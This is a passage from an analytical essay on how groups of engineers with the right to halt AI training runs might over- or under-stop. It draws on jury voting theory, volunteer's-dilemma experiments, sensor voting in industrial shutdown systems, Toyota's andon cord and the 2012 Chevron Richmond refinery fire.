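Criminal juries are a closer parallel. Many can convict only if every juror agrees, so one juror can block a conviction by voting to acquit, just as one engineer can stop a run.

| Jury | Training run |
|---|---|
| A juror votes to convict | A holder lets the run continue |
| A juror votes to acquit | A holder says stop |
| Conviction requires unanimity | One-may-stop rule |
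| The jury convicts an innocent defendant | Missed stop |
| The jury acquits a guilty defendant | Wrongful stop |

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring a unanimous verdict can fail to protect innocent defendants if jurors vote strategically. That protection is the usual argument for unanimity, which is also expected to let more of the guilty go free. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt knows that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If they do, they have probably seen evidence of guilt, and her own doubt is probably misplaced. She may therefore vote to convict. Every juror can reason this way, so the jury may convict an innocent defendant whom several jurors privately thought innocent.

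*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies the argument to agents who can each start something, and shows that they cannot all simply follow their own impressions. If all the others did, a rational agent would defer to them. But if the others always defer, their behavior reveals nothing about what they think, so she should trust her own impression. The agents can avoid this circle if each acts on her impression only some of the time. The others' behavior is then just informative enough to make her indifferent between following her impression and deferring.

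In a simple version for halting, each engineer sees either a good sign or a bad sign, rather than a graded estimate. Suppose good and bad runs are equally common, each engineer's sign is right 75% of the time, and missed and wrongful stops do equal harm. An engineer who sees a good sign lets the run continue, and one who sees a bad sign lets it continue with probability σ and otherwise says stop. Each engineer therefore lets a good run continue with probability a = 0.75 + 0.25σ, and a bad run with probability b = 0.25 + 0.75σ.

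A worried engineer's own sign makes the odds 1 to 3 that the run is good. If she is the decisive holder, all n − 1 colleagues are letting it continue, which multiplies those odds by (a/b)^(n − 1). She is indifferent when the result is even odds, so in equilibrium

(a/b)^(n − 1) = 3.

With six engineers, this gives σ = 0.64, so a worried engineer says stop only about a third of the time. The table compares this equilibrium with engineers who always follow their own signs.

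| Holders | How often a worried holder says stop | Wrongful stops | Missed stops | Wrongful stops if all follow their signs | Missed stops if all follow their signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% | 58% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 36% | 43% | 15% | 82% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 11% | 43% | 18% | 99.7% | practically never |
| Very many | close to 0% | 42% | 19% | 100% | never |

Strategic engineers no longer stop almost all the good runs, but they let many bad ones through, and they let more through as their number grows. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find the same pattern in juries. Requiring unanimity can make both errors likely, and a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants. They show that under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of the votes short of unanimity, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the jury grows. In the example, a majority vote of twenty-one engineers is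 wrong less than 1% of the time.

The result is less alarming for AI work when missed stops do much more harm than wrongful ones. If they are ten times as harmful, twenty strategic engineers miss only 0.6% of bad runs, but they also stop 79% of good ones. How much a worried engineer should defer to the others also depends on the size of the group. In a group of six, she should say stop every time she sees a bad sign only if a missed stop is at least 81 times as harmful as a wrongful one. In a group of twenty, it would have to be several hundred million times as harmful.

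The example also supports Armstrong's remark about roles. If the group lets one engineer decide and the others never use their halt rights, it is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 30% for twenty strategic engineers with equal rights. Yet in the earlier model, with graded estimates, twenty engineers who adjusted did better than one. An engineer with a graded estimate can stop only when the evidence is strong. If she sees only a good or bad sign, all her alarms are equally strong, so she can only ignore some of them at random. A company that wants its engineers to use judgment about when to stop should therefore give them tests that show how bad a result is, not just whether the model passed.

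### Jury experiments

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this theory with groups of three or six people facing a decision like a jury's. Each person had private information about which answer was right. Some groups needed a majority vote to choose the equivalent of a conviction, and others needed a unanimous one. The experimenters also varied whether members could deliberate before voting.

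When the vote to convict had to be unanimous, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed toward innocence. This roughly matches the theory and is the strongest evidence here that ordinary people discount their own doubts when others can also block a decision. But the model explained individual votes better than group verdicts, which differed from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions.

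Under unanimity, a single vote can decide the outcome, so small departures from strategic behavior by individuals can change the group's results a lot. If one of the six engineers in the example always follows her own sign while the other five behave strategically, missed stops fall from 15% to 5% and wrongful stops rise from 43% to 53%. One stubborn person thus restores much of the rule's intended protection, along with much of its bias. To predict how often its halt rights will stop good runs, a company therefore needs to know how its most stubborn engineers behave, not just its typical ones.

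### When holders can talk first

In the basic theory, jurors vote without talking to each other first, which is rare among real jurors and engineers. If everyone wants the same thing and honestly reports what they know, discussion gives them all the same information. They should then agree on what to do, so the number of votes required to stop hardly matters.

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) tested how talking affects groups that decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members wanted the same outcome in some groups and had conflicting interests in others. When members could not talk, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions that theory predicts. Talking made these differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. This supports the advice from Bostrom and colleagues to pool information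 first. It also suggests that a rule letting any one member stop the work may be much less biased in a team that discusses its results.

The improvement depends on how easy it is to talk. When later experimenters made communication costly, the differences between voting rules returned, because people kept communicating at a high rate only under a consensus rule. Engineers' time is expensive too, especially when a large training run sits idle while they argue. But a rule that lets one person block a decision gives everyone else a reason to find out what that person is worried about.

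People may also hold back if they worry about how they will look. In experiments with committee members who had careers to think of, groups combined their information less well when outsiders could see what each member did than when they met in secret, although the subjects revealed more under scrutiny than theory predicted. Still, a company that publishes the name of everyone who votes to stop a run may hear fewer honest doubts.

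Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, another reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, considers communication and mistrials. A split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal, and prosecutors can try the case again. If acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters both when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit. The others' votes suggest guilt in the first situation but innocence in the second, so she no longer has such a clear reason to vote against her own impression.

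In halting decisions, the equivalent of a mistrial is a fresh review. Suppose a run continues if all the engineers want it to, ends if they all want it stopped, and goes to new reviewers if they disagree. A worried engineer can then say so without ending the run alone. If she defers to her colleagues instead, she now risks preventing a unanimous decision to stop, because they may be worried too. This rule causes delays, since even competent groups will often disagree.

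### Objecting without a veto

Under the one-may-stop rule, an engineer who is only slightly worried has to choose between letting the run continue and ending it.

A majority rule with veto power gives each holder a third choice. She can vote to continue, vote to stop, or veto. The run halts if a majority votes to stop or if anyone vetoes it. Each holder can still stop the run alone, but she can also vote to stop without vetoing and see whether others agree.

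For ordinary errors of judgment, adding a veto to a majority vote changes little. Suppose five engineers, with the normally distributed errors used earlier, can stop a run by majority vote or by a single veto. Each votes to stop if her estimate is negative, and vetoes if it is below −2. They wrongly stop a run worth +1 in 3.7% of cases, compared with 3.1% under a plain majority and 58% under the one-may-stop rule. They fail to stop a run worth −1 in 2.1% of cases, compared with 3.1% under a plain majority.

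The veto matters much more when only one person can see the danger. Suppose a run looks worth +1 to four of the five engineers, but the fifth has run a test that correctly puts it at −3. All five estimates also contain random errors. A majority vote halts the run only 12% of the time, because at least two of the other four must also vote to stop by mistake. With the veto, the group halts it 86% of the time.

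This arrangement works only if engineers save the veto for serious alarms. They have reason to do so, because a veto changes the outcome only when fewer than half the votes are for stopping. An engineer should therefore use it only when her own evidence outweighs her colleagues' judgment. An engineer who overrates her own judgment will veto at the first doubt. If all five do this, the group will have the same 58% rate of wrongful stops as under the one-may-stop rule.

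### Waiting for someone else to do it

In the cases discussed so far, engineers hold back because their colleagues might know better. They may also hold back when they are certain the run is bad, if stopping it would have personal consequences, such as an angry manager or a week spent explaining the decision.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his model, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice. Each would rather someone else made it, but if nobody does, they all lose. The best choice for each member depends on what the others do, so an engineer should stop the run if nobody else will, and otherwise leave it alone.

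Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke describe the game with a benefit of 1 for everyone and a cost of c for each volunteer. Suppose that c is less than 1, and each of n engineers stops the run with probability x. An engineer who stops it gets 1 − c. One who waits gets 1 if at least one of the others stops it, and nothing otherwise, so on average she gets 1 − (1 − x)^(n − 1). In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, the two must be equal, which gives

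(1 − x)^(n − 1) = c.

The chance that nobody stops the run is (1 − x)^n, which equals c^(n/(n − 1)). As n grows, the exponent falls toward 1, so this chance rises toward c. These are the results when stopping costs an engineer a tenth of what she gains from it:

| Engineers | Chance that each stops the run | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
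| 20 | 11% | 8.9% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 10% |

Adding engineers makes missed stops more likely here, although it was supposed to make them practically impossible under the one-may-stop rule, because each new engineer gives the others another reason to wait. *Let George Do It* notes the same feature of Diekmann's game, in which larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. The engineers gain nothing on average by waiting, since each gets 1 − c, the same as she would get by stopping the run herself.

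The seriousness of this problem depends on how much an engineer cares about preventing the harm compared with avoiding trouble for herself. If preventing a disaster matters to her a thousand times as much, c is only 0.001, and even a very large group fails to act at most 0.1% of the time. But she is rarely certain that the run is bad. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is, the expected benefit of stopping it is a hundred times smaller, and the effective c rises to 0.1, as in the table. The dilemma therefore matters most when the evidence of danger is weak, even if the possible disaster is enormous.

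### Do larger groups fail to act?

The volunteer's dilemma offers an explanation for why a bystander is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968 as diffusion of responsibility. Laboratory and field experiments with the game have mostly found that each person also volunteers less often in a larger group.

The prediction that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer has held up less well. Experiments have not confirmed it, and people volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. Each person can volunteer less often in a larger group without making the group more likely to fail, because there are more people who might act. If each of two people acts 60% of the time, or each of five acts 31% of the time, someone acts about 84% of the time in both cases. Adding people may therefore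 neither increase nor reduce protection. *Let George Do It* observes that many large groups overcome free riding, and Peña and colleagues point to empirical and theoretical work in which group size has a positive effect.

Whether people volunteer also depends on how the burden is distributed. In theory, people volunteer more readily if the volunteers split the burden. Students at the University of Berne answered a questionnaire about such cases, and their responses went in the predicted direction, although the exact numbers did not fit the theory. Engineers who stop a run together may also share the blame, which is an argument for letting them act jointly. When the burden differs from person to person, the results better fit the idea that everyone expects one obvious person to volunteer. A safety lead whose job is to stop runs would be an obvious choice, but her colleagues may then leave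 every decision to stop to her, including those about the dangers she knows least about.

Reluctance to stop offsets the curse's bias toward stopping, but it is a crude remedy. Suppose there are twenty engineers, and each one who thinks a run is bad stops it only 11% of the time, as in the table. The chance that they wrongly stop a run worth +1 falls from 97% to 31%, but the chance that they fail to stop a run worth −1 rises from almost zero to 13%. Using the adjusted threshold of −1.84 instead reduces these chances to 4% and 1%.

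The threshold works better because it removes only the weakest alarms, whereas reluctance unrelated to the evidence removes strong and weak ones alike. Reluctance would do less damage if the most worried engineers were also the most willing to accept the personal consequences of stopping a run. That is plausible, because they expect to prevent the most harm. But those consequences also depend on things unrelated to the run, such as how secure an engineer's job is. A company that relied on fear to prevent wrongful stops would silence its most vulnerable employees first, however good their evidence was.

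### From the laboratory to a training run

The laboratory evidence comes from juries and volunteering games, which only partly resemble a decision to halt AI work. Subjects are often students playing for small sums, and they are usually told how many people are in the group and how reliable their private information is. An engineer deciding whether to halt may not know either of these things, and both affect how much to adjust for the fact that others can also stop.

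Subjects in an experiment can also get more practice than an engineer does, because they can play many similar rounds and learn from the results. If one run in a hundred is bad, an engineer who reviews ten runs a year will see about one bad run in a decade. When she stops a run, she may not learn what would have happened, because nobody finishes it. She may therefore never develop the habits that people pick up through repeated play, or she may learn from years of harmless alarms to ignore the next one.

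The payoffs are different too. An experimenter can make everyone in the group gain equally from a correct decision, which rules out conflicts of value and private losses. At an AI company, the engineer who stops a run bears some of the loss herself, while most of the people who would suffer from a disaster work elsewhere. A student's behavior when she can lose only a small sum is also weak evidence of what someone would do when she thinks many lives might be at risk. She might dismiss the danger as too unlikely to act on, or be so afraid of missing it that she stops at the slightest doubt.

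The experiments show that people who have never heard of the unilateralist's curse discount their private doubts when others can also block a decision, so the simple model probably overstates how often a group would stop good work. They don't show how large the overstatement is for a team of engineers. A company could measure that directly by asking each engineer to record a private estimate before every review, then checking how low the estimates were among those who said stop and among those who stayed silent.

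## What happens where one person or one sensor can stop the work

Automatic shutdown systems are the closest practical match to the simple model of halting, because fear and strategy don't affect a sensor's readings. In a refinery or chemical plant, such a system measures something like the pressure in a vessel and closes valves if it rises too far. The system can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong (a wrongful stop, which engineers call a spurious trip) or fail to act in a real emergency (a missed stop).

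### Voting among sensors

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) uses the example of a pipeline with two safety valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so in an emergency the flow continues only if both stick open. But either valve can also close by mistake, so adding the second valve makes failures to stop much rarer and doubles the rate of mistaken stops. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* (Lundteigen and Rausand) summarizes this as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations".

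Engineers soften the trade-off by requiring a set number of sensors to agree before the plant shuts down. A one-of-two system shuts it down if either sensor gives an alarm, a two-of-two system needs both, and a two-of-three system needs any two of three. These are quorum rules with sensors as the holders of the right to halt. A k-of-n system still responds to an emergency when n − k of its sensors are dead, and it keeps the plant running when k − 1 of them give false alarms. The two numbers add up to n − 1, so each added sensor lets the designer tolerate one more failure of one kind or the other. One-of-three tolerates two dead sensors but no false alarms, two-of-three tolerates one of each, and two-of-four, which is common in nuclear reactors, tolerates two dead sensors and one false alarm.

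Suppose each sensor gives s false alarms a year and fails silently d times a year. Staff notice a false alarm immediately and take r years (a small fraction of one) to repair the sensor. A silent failure stays hidden until the next test, and the tests are T years apart. If failures are rare and independent, Ye's formulas give these approximations:

| Rule | Spurious shutdowns per year | Chance of failing to shut down when needed |
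|---|---|---|
| One sensor | s | dT/2 |
| One of two | 2s | (dT)²/3 |
| Two of two | 2s²r | dT |
| One of three | 3s | (dT)³/4 |
| Two of three | 6s²r | (dT)² |
| Two of four | 12s²r | (dT)³ |

The two-of-three entries show how these formulas are derived. The three sensors together produce first false alarms at a rate of 3s a year. A first false alarm shuts the plant down only if one of the other two sensors also gives a false alarm before the repair is finished, which has a probability of about 2sr. The rate of false shutdowns is therefore about 6s²r a year. The system misses an emergency if at least two sensors are dead. Any given pair is dead for an average of (dT)²/3 of the time between tests, and there are three pairs, so the probability of missing an emergency is (dT)².

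Dirt, wear or a bad calibration can disable several sensors together. The usual way to account for these common-cause failures is to assume that a fraction β of all failures affects every sensor at once. This adds βdT/2 to the chance of a missed emergency under every rule that still works after one sensor fails, and βs to the yearly rate of spurious shutdowns under every rule that requires more than one alarm. The independent failure rates are multiplied by 1 − β.

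Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years and fails silently once in fifty years. Staff test the sensors every year and repair a false alarm in just under four days, so s = 0.1, d = 0.02, T = 1 and r = 0.01. The table compares independent failures with a case where 5% of failures are shared.

| Rule | Spurious shutdowns, independent | Spurious shutdowns, 5% shared | Missed emergencies, independent | Missed emergencies, 5% shared |
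|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | every 10 years | every 10 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One of two | every 5 years | every 5 years | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Two of two | every 5,000 years | every 190 years | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| One of three | every 3.3 years | every 3.3 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Two of three | every 1,700 years | every 180 years | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,200 |
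| Two of four | every 830 years | every 160 years | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If sensors fail independently, adding a third sensor to a system where either of two can stop the work makes missed emergencies 67 times rarer. If one failure in twenty disables all the sensors at once, the third sensor makes missed emergencies only about 20% rarer. In that case, adding more sensors cannot bring the chance of missing an emergency below 1 in 2,000, which is the chance that a shared failure has disabled them all.

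### Why engineers give up the lone alarm

A two-of-three system is a compromise. According to PTQ (2024), a refining trade magazine, it is no better than one-of-two at shutting down in an emergency and no better than two-of-two at avoiding spurious shutdowns. But unlike either two-sensor system, it is far better than a single sensor at both.

The comparison with one-of-three is closer to the question of halt rights, because the sensors are the same and only the number of alarms needed for a shutdown changes. If 5% of failures are shared, requiring a second alarm makes spurious shutdowns 54 times rarer and missed emergencies 1.7 times more common. With one real emergency every ten years, shutting down on a single alarm is the better rule only if a missed emergency does more than about 8,200 times as much harm as a spurious shutdown.

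Some disasters are that bad, so this alone doesn't settle the matter. But the calculation treats a spurious shutdown as only a nuisance, when it can also be dangerous. Ye notes that people can make dangerous mistakes while investigating each shutdown and restarting the process. Lundteigen and Rausand add that stopping and restarting stresses the equipment. Worst of all, operators who no longer trust a system may switch it off. In the example, the one-of-three system loses its whole safety advantage over two-of-three if operators bypass it for a little over three hours a year. They could easily do that if it shuts down a healthy plant every three years or so.

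An operator who wants the protection of a one-of-three system can instead buy a fourth sensor and require two of the four to agree before the plant shuts down. This two-of-four system misses almost exactly as few emergencies as one-of-three and causes about one-fiftieth as many spurious shutdowns. In the halting model, too, a larger group with a quorum did better than a small group in which anyone could stop the run.

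A fourth sensor also makes testing easier. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff can disconnect one channel (a sensor and its electronics), and the other three then work as a two-of-three system. If they instead leave the tested channel in its alarm state, one more alarm will shut the reactor down. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a supplier's fact sheet, some plants test that way, but many now disconnect the channel, which avoids giving any one sensor the power to stop the reactor during the test. The regulator allows the disconnection for a limited time because it adds very little risk.

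### What reactor records show

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Study* shows how much shared failures matter in real equipment. It reviewed about 2,400 events from 1984 to 1998 at American reactors built by Combustion Engineering to estimate how often the automatic shutdown system would fail when needed. It estimated about one failure in 140,000 demands, with shared failures accounting for about 99% of that rate. A designer who counted only independent failures would have estimated about one failure in 14 million demands, a rate about a hundred times too low.

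Across reactors from all manufacturers, about 80% of shared failures came from ordinary wear or from parts that had drifted out of specification. These failures typically degraded the equipment without disabling it completely.

The study also estimated the effect of a human operator who can shut the reactor down by hand and fails to do so 1% of the time. A fully independent operator would cut failures by 99%, but the estimated reduction was 78% in one design and only 13% in another, presumably because a person's shutdown order passes through some of the same relays and breakers as a sensor's. Giving more people the right to halt work helps little if all their orders depend on the same switch.

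Shared causes can produce wrongful stops as well. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that a hidden software defect can set off a safety system when there is no emergency. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of sunlight reflected into a flame detector. If three detectors face the same window, the same sunlight can trigger all of them, so requiring two of the three to agree would not prevent the false stop.

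So sensors behave much as the halting model predicts, as long as the model includes shared errors. But nearly every part of that prediction depends on a sensor giving an alarm whenever its reading crosses the threshold, and people raise alarms less consistently than that.

### Toyota's cord

The best-known right to halt work in industry began with looms that stopped by themselves when a thread broke. Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the Toyota car company, built them so that one worker could look after many looms without weaving yards of faulty cloth. Toyota later applied the idea to people on its assembly lines. A worker who notices a defect or falls behind pulls a cord that runs along the line. Pulling it lights up the worker's station on an overhead board, so it is called the andon cord, after the Japanese word for a lantern.

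When a worker pulls the cord, a tune plays and the team leader, who is responsible for a handful of workers, walks over to help while the car keeps moving through the station. If the two of them solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the station, they pull the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise the line stops at that point, by which time workers at the other stations have finished their current tasks.

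Pulling the cord is therefore a call for help that needs nobody's permission, and the line will stop unless somebody steps in by a deadline. A mistaken pull takes about a minute of a team leader's time, which avoids most of the harm a lone false alarm could do. Pulling the cord also brings a second person to look at the problem, whereas in a simple vote a silent colleague may never have looked at it.

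The arrangement depends on the team leader's judgment. Suppose five workers, with the error rates assumed in the halting model, can each pull the cord, and the leader then decides alone whether to stop the line, with the same error rates. Wrongful stops fall from 58% to 9%, but missed stops rise from almost zero to 16% because the leader wrongly overrules about one in six valid alarms. If the leader is wrong only 1% of the time, both errors occur about 1% of the time or less. That accuracy is realistic on an assembly line, where anyone can see that a bolt is missing, but it is harder to achieve when two competent people can look at the same danger and disagree.

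Because the line stops only after a delay, workers in a factory may pull the cord all day while the line rarely stops. To use the cord as evidence about the unilateralist's curse, a researcher would have to count separately the pulls, the stops and the stops that turned out to be justified.

### When stopping is part of the job

Many dangerous industries have a broader rule called stop-work authority, which lets workers of any rank halt any task that seems unsafe. The oil company Chevron's version has four steps: stop, notify, correct and resume. On paper, this is the one-may-stop rule applied to thousands of people, and the simple model predicts that such a company would hardly get anything done.

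Researchers have seldom studied how workers use the authority to stop work. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that a written authority to stop needs the support of the procedures, the equipment and the people around the worker, because stopping depends on these as well as on the worker's willingness.

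Some obstacles were personal, such as fear of how others would react or doubts about one's own credibility. Others came from a worker's position, including inexperience and an insecure job. People also disagreed about whether a task was dangerous. Support from managers and teammates helped, as did the written policy, because workers could cite it as the reason for stopping. Focus groups are good for finding reasons like these, but they rely on what people say about stopping, so they can't show how often people do it.

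*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports what a researcher saw while riding along with six repair crews, ten workers in all, at a water company over three months. The researcher noted each time a crew left a job unfinished or considered doing so. Workers who were alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, and work stopped on at least one job on more than half of the days observed. Rae was also an author of the focus-group study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

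Hardly anyone thought of handing back a job as a safety decision. Crews did it because another crew had better tools or more people, because their shift was ending, or because the repair would have cut off a neighborhood's water around dinnertime. Dispatchers expected it and didn't ask for a justification. New workers learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

That rate of stopping is much higher than the accounts of frightened workers suggest, but it is weak evidence of the curse. The study counted any decision not to finish a job as planned, and most of these had little to do with danger. It also did not assess which jobs the first crew could have finished safely, so it gives no rate of wrongful stops. It does show that people readily stop work when little is lost by stopping and somebody else can carry on.

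When these conditions were missing, crews kept working. They were reluctant to leave a customer without water or a hole open in the street, and they also carried on if a job was urgent and no other crew was free. Formal rules influenced them less than these pressures did. All but one of the crews said their safety checklists had at least one item they couldn't comply with, which they ticked, crossed out or left blank. They reasoned that stopping would achieve nothing because the next crew would face the same conditions with the same tools. Only one job stopped over a checklist requirement. It was beside a railway and needed a lookout, and stopping was worthwhile because the company could supply one for the next crew.

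The crews' reasoning applies to any right to halt work. Whether to stop depends on how dangerous the work is now and on what will be different when it resumes. A worker who expects the job to restart tomorrow unchanged has little reason to stop it today.

### The leak at Richmond

A fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, shows what can happen when stopping is expensive. On August 6, 2012, staff found a leak in a pipe connected to the crude unit, where the refinery heats crude oil and separates it into products. They couldn't isolate the pipe, so they had to shut down the whole unit to stop the flow completely. Instead they kept it running while firefighters removed the pipe's insulation to find where it was leaking. Two hours after staff discovered the leak, the pipe ruptured and a cloud of vapor engulfed the people around it. The fire endangered 19 workers, and more than 15,000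 residents sought medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Its *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) finds that two hours would have been enough for an emergency shutdown, or at least to make the unit much safer. Forty people entered the unit while the pipe was leaking, and Chevron's policy allowed any of them to stop the work. None formally did, even after a flash fire broke out while the insulation was being removed.

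In the simple model, this is almost impossible. If each of forty people independently had an 84% chance of recognizing the danger and stopping, the chance that nobody would stop would be less than one in 10^31. Two factors that the model omits explain most of the difference.

One problem was shared error. Some of the firefighters believed that the liquid in the pipe was at about 130°F, when it was close to 640°F. Nobody deciding what to do knew how thin the pipe had become, because an inspection the year before had measured a neighboring section made of steel that corroded more slowly. The Board thinks that some of the responders would probably have objected if they had known the temperature. Designers of shutdown systems call this a common-cause failure, and another forty people with the same information would have done little to make a halt more likely.

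But some people did see the danger and still didn't stop the work. Several recommended a shutdown and left the decision to the managers present. One told investigators that he gave his opinion and walked away so that the head operator could decide. Another had suggested stopping to reconsider, because he suspected the leak was higher up the pipe. A manager answered that this was an emergency and the job had to be done right away. The worker recalled that everybody seemed to agree, and said, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

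This worker gave both of the reasons for holding back that theorists have modeled: the others agreed, and stopping would have bad personal consequences, as in the volunteer's dilemma. But the agreement was weak evidence, since many of the others were relying on the same mistaken facts.

Workers at Richmond did use stop-work authority effectively in smaller matters, such as when somebody skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment or worked at a height without proper precautions. Those stops briefly interrupted one task, whereas shutting down the crude unit would have interrupted a large part of the refinery, in front of the people who ran it. The Board describes the same problem after a 1999 fire killed four people at the Tosco refinery in nearby Martinez. Tosco's managers said that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have done so. The Board replied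 that pressure to finish is greatest once a job is under way, when idle contractors and equipment cost money and a worker may have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions.

Tosco's defense also shows how a company can use the right to halt work against the workers who hold it. Havinga and colleagues observe that a policy permitting workers to stop unsafe work often also requires them to, so after an accident the company can blame those who didn't.

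People may thus be least willing to use a right to halt work where it matters most. The harm from a missed stop is usually greatest in large, tightly connected operations, and so is the loss from stopping one. The same problem could affect proposals to bring the practice to AI, such as the emergency pauses that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) would let technical staff start. A large training run is more like a crude unit than a leaking water main, because no second crew is waiting to take it over.

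The Board recommended deciding in advance which conditions require a shutdown, so that people in an emergency need less courage and only have to check whether those conditions are met. Chevron has since adopted a leak protocol that would have required a shutdown at Richmond. A rule like this makes people behave more like sensors and, like a sensor, responds only to the dangers its designers thought of.

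### How often workers hold back

Surveys of the Richmond workforce before the fire give some idea of how common this reluctance was. In 2008, 389 operators and mechanics answered a question about stopping unsafe work. While 95% said they should be willing to stop anyone at any time, 68% said they actually would. Another 19% said they would do so only within their own team, and 7% said they would rarely or never do it.

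The Board also reports that from 2008 to 2010, the share of operators and mechanics who said that stopping work could get a person in trouble rose from 7% to 12%, and the share of managers and engineers who would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%. It calls these changes statistically significant, but that seems to depend on treating the 2008 figures as exact. If both years count as samples and the test covers all four possible answers, differences this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time for the operators and mechanics and 37% of the time for the managers and engineers. The gap between 95% and 68% is far too large to be due to chance.

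According to Insurance Journal (2015), Chevron accepted several of the Board's findings but disputed its account of the refinery, saying that the company's own surveys showed that employees and contractors felt supported. The surveys in the Board's report are consistent with both views. In 2008, 42% of operators and mechanics said that people who stopped unsafe work knew they would be backed, which was the most common answer but not a majority.

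In a footnote, the Board cites a 2010 survey by the RAD Group, a consultancy, that found a lower figure. The 2,600 workers surveyed, most of them in oil and gas services, said they directly intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They said they worried that the other person would get angry or defensive, and they doubted that they could stop the act effectively. The figure depends on what workers remembered and chose to report, and many unsafe acts are small, so it may not apply to someone who sees a disaster coming.

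Even so, the two percentages give a rough idea of how reluctance affects the curse. The earlier calculation for reluctant engineers assumed that each acted on 11% of her alarms. The table repeats it with these percentages instead.

| Share of alarms acted on | Wrongful stops, 5 holders | Missed stops, 5 holders | Wrongful stops, 20 holders | Missed stops, 20 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 0.01% | 97% | practically never |
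| 68% | 44% | 1.4% | 90% | 1 in 24 million |
| 39% | 27% | 14% | 72% | 1 in 2,800 |

If twenty workers can each halt a run, they would stop most of the good runs even if each ignored three alarms in five. This reluctance reduces the bias toward stopping but does not remove it. In a group of five, the same reluctance does more harm, because one bad run in seven then goes ahead.

The figures for missed stops are probably too optimistic, because they assume that people decide independently whether to act. If ten people at Richmond had serious doubts, and each had a separate 39% chance of acting on them, somebody would have stopped the work more than 99% of the time. A common cause would better explain their silence. The same manager was insisting on the job in front of all of them, and most of them may have thought the decision belonged to someone more senior. Adding more people who can stop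 the work helps less if they are all reluctant for the same reason, just as adding sensors helps less if they all have the same defect.

### What accident records miss

The case studies may make people look more reluctant to stop work than they are, because investigators arrive only after something has gone wrong. Imagine two refineries that each have 1,000 unsafe jobs a year, where one in ten of the unsafe jobs that continue ends in an accident. At the first, workers stop 950 of the unsafe jobs, and five of the other 50 end in accidents. At the second, workers stop only 500, and 50 accidents follow. Investigators will find at both refineries that nobody stopped the jobs that ended in accidents, and the individual reports may read much alike, because no one investigates the first refinery's 950 justified stops.

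Counting accidents would reveal the difference only if someone knew how many unsafe jobs each refinery had. That number is hard to find because it includes jobs that workers thought were dangerous but did not stop, and finished without injury. No accident reveals these jobs, and the workers have little reason to mention them.

Hindsight distorts the record too. After an explosion, a witness may remember a vague unease as a clear warning. People who felt just as uneasy about a leak that turned out to be harmless will have forgotten it, and nobody will interview them. So the accounts from Richmond are good evidence of why people stayed silent, but not of how often doubts like theirs are right.

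Wrongful stops are harder still to count. Engineers at a power station can usually tell that a shutdown was spurious by examining the sensor and finding the fault. When a person stops a job, the crew normally changes something before resuming it, so nobody knows whether the original plan would have worked. The central prediction of the unilateralist's curse therefore remains largely untested among real workers. Given the evidence that people hold back, they probably stop work less often than the model predicts, but that evidence doesn't show that they stop it too rarely.

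Engineers test a sensor by simulating a dangerous reading on a schedule and checking whether the system responds, which is why the interval between tests appears in the formulas. A company could test people by staging a hazard or slipping a falsified result into a review and recording who objects. It could also stage harmless cases that look alarming, to measure wrongful stops. These tests would have to closely resemble real situations. Havinga and colleagues cite aviation research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge their superiors during exercises, but the wider training programs that included it have not been found to make flying safer.

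## Who has stopped AI work, and who could go on

AI developers have published a good deal about when they would stop work on a dangerous model, but much less about who could stop it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. Meta, for example, committed to stop developing a model that reached Meta's critical risk threshold if the company couldn't reduce the risk. Amazon and xAI set conditions only for release.

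With these conditions, as with the leak protocol Chevron adopted after the Richmond fire, the company decides in advance what calls for a stop. But somebody still has to judge whether a model meets the condition, and somebody has to give the order.

### Who can give the order

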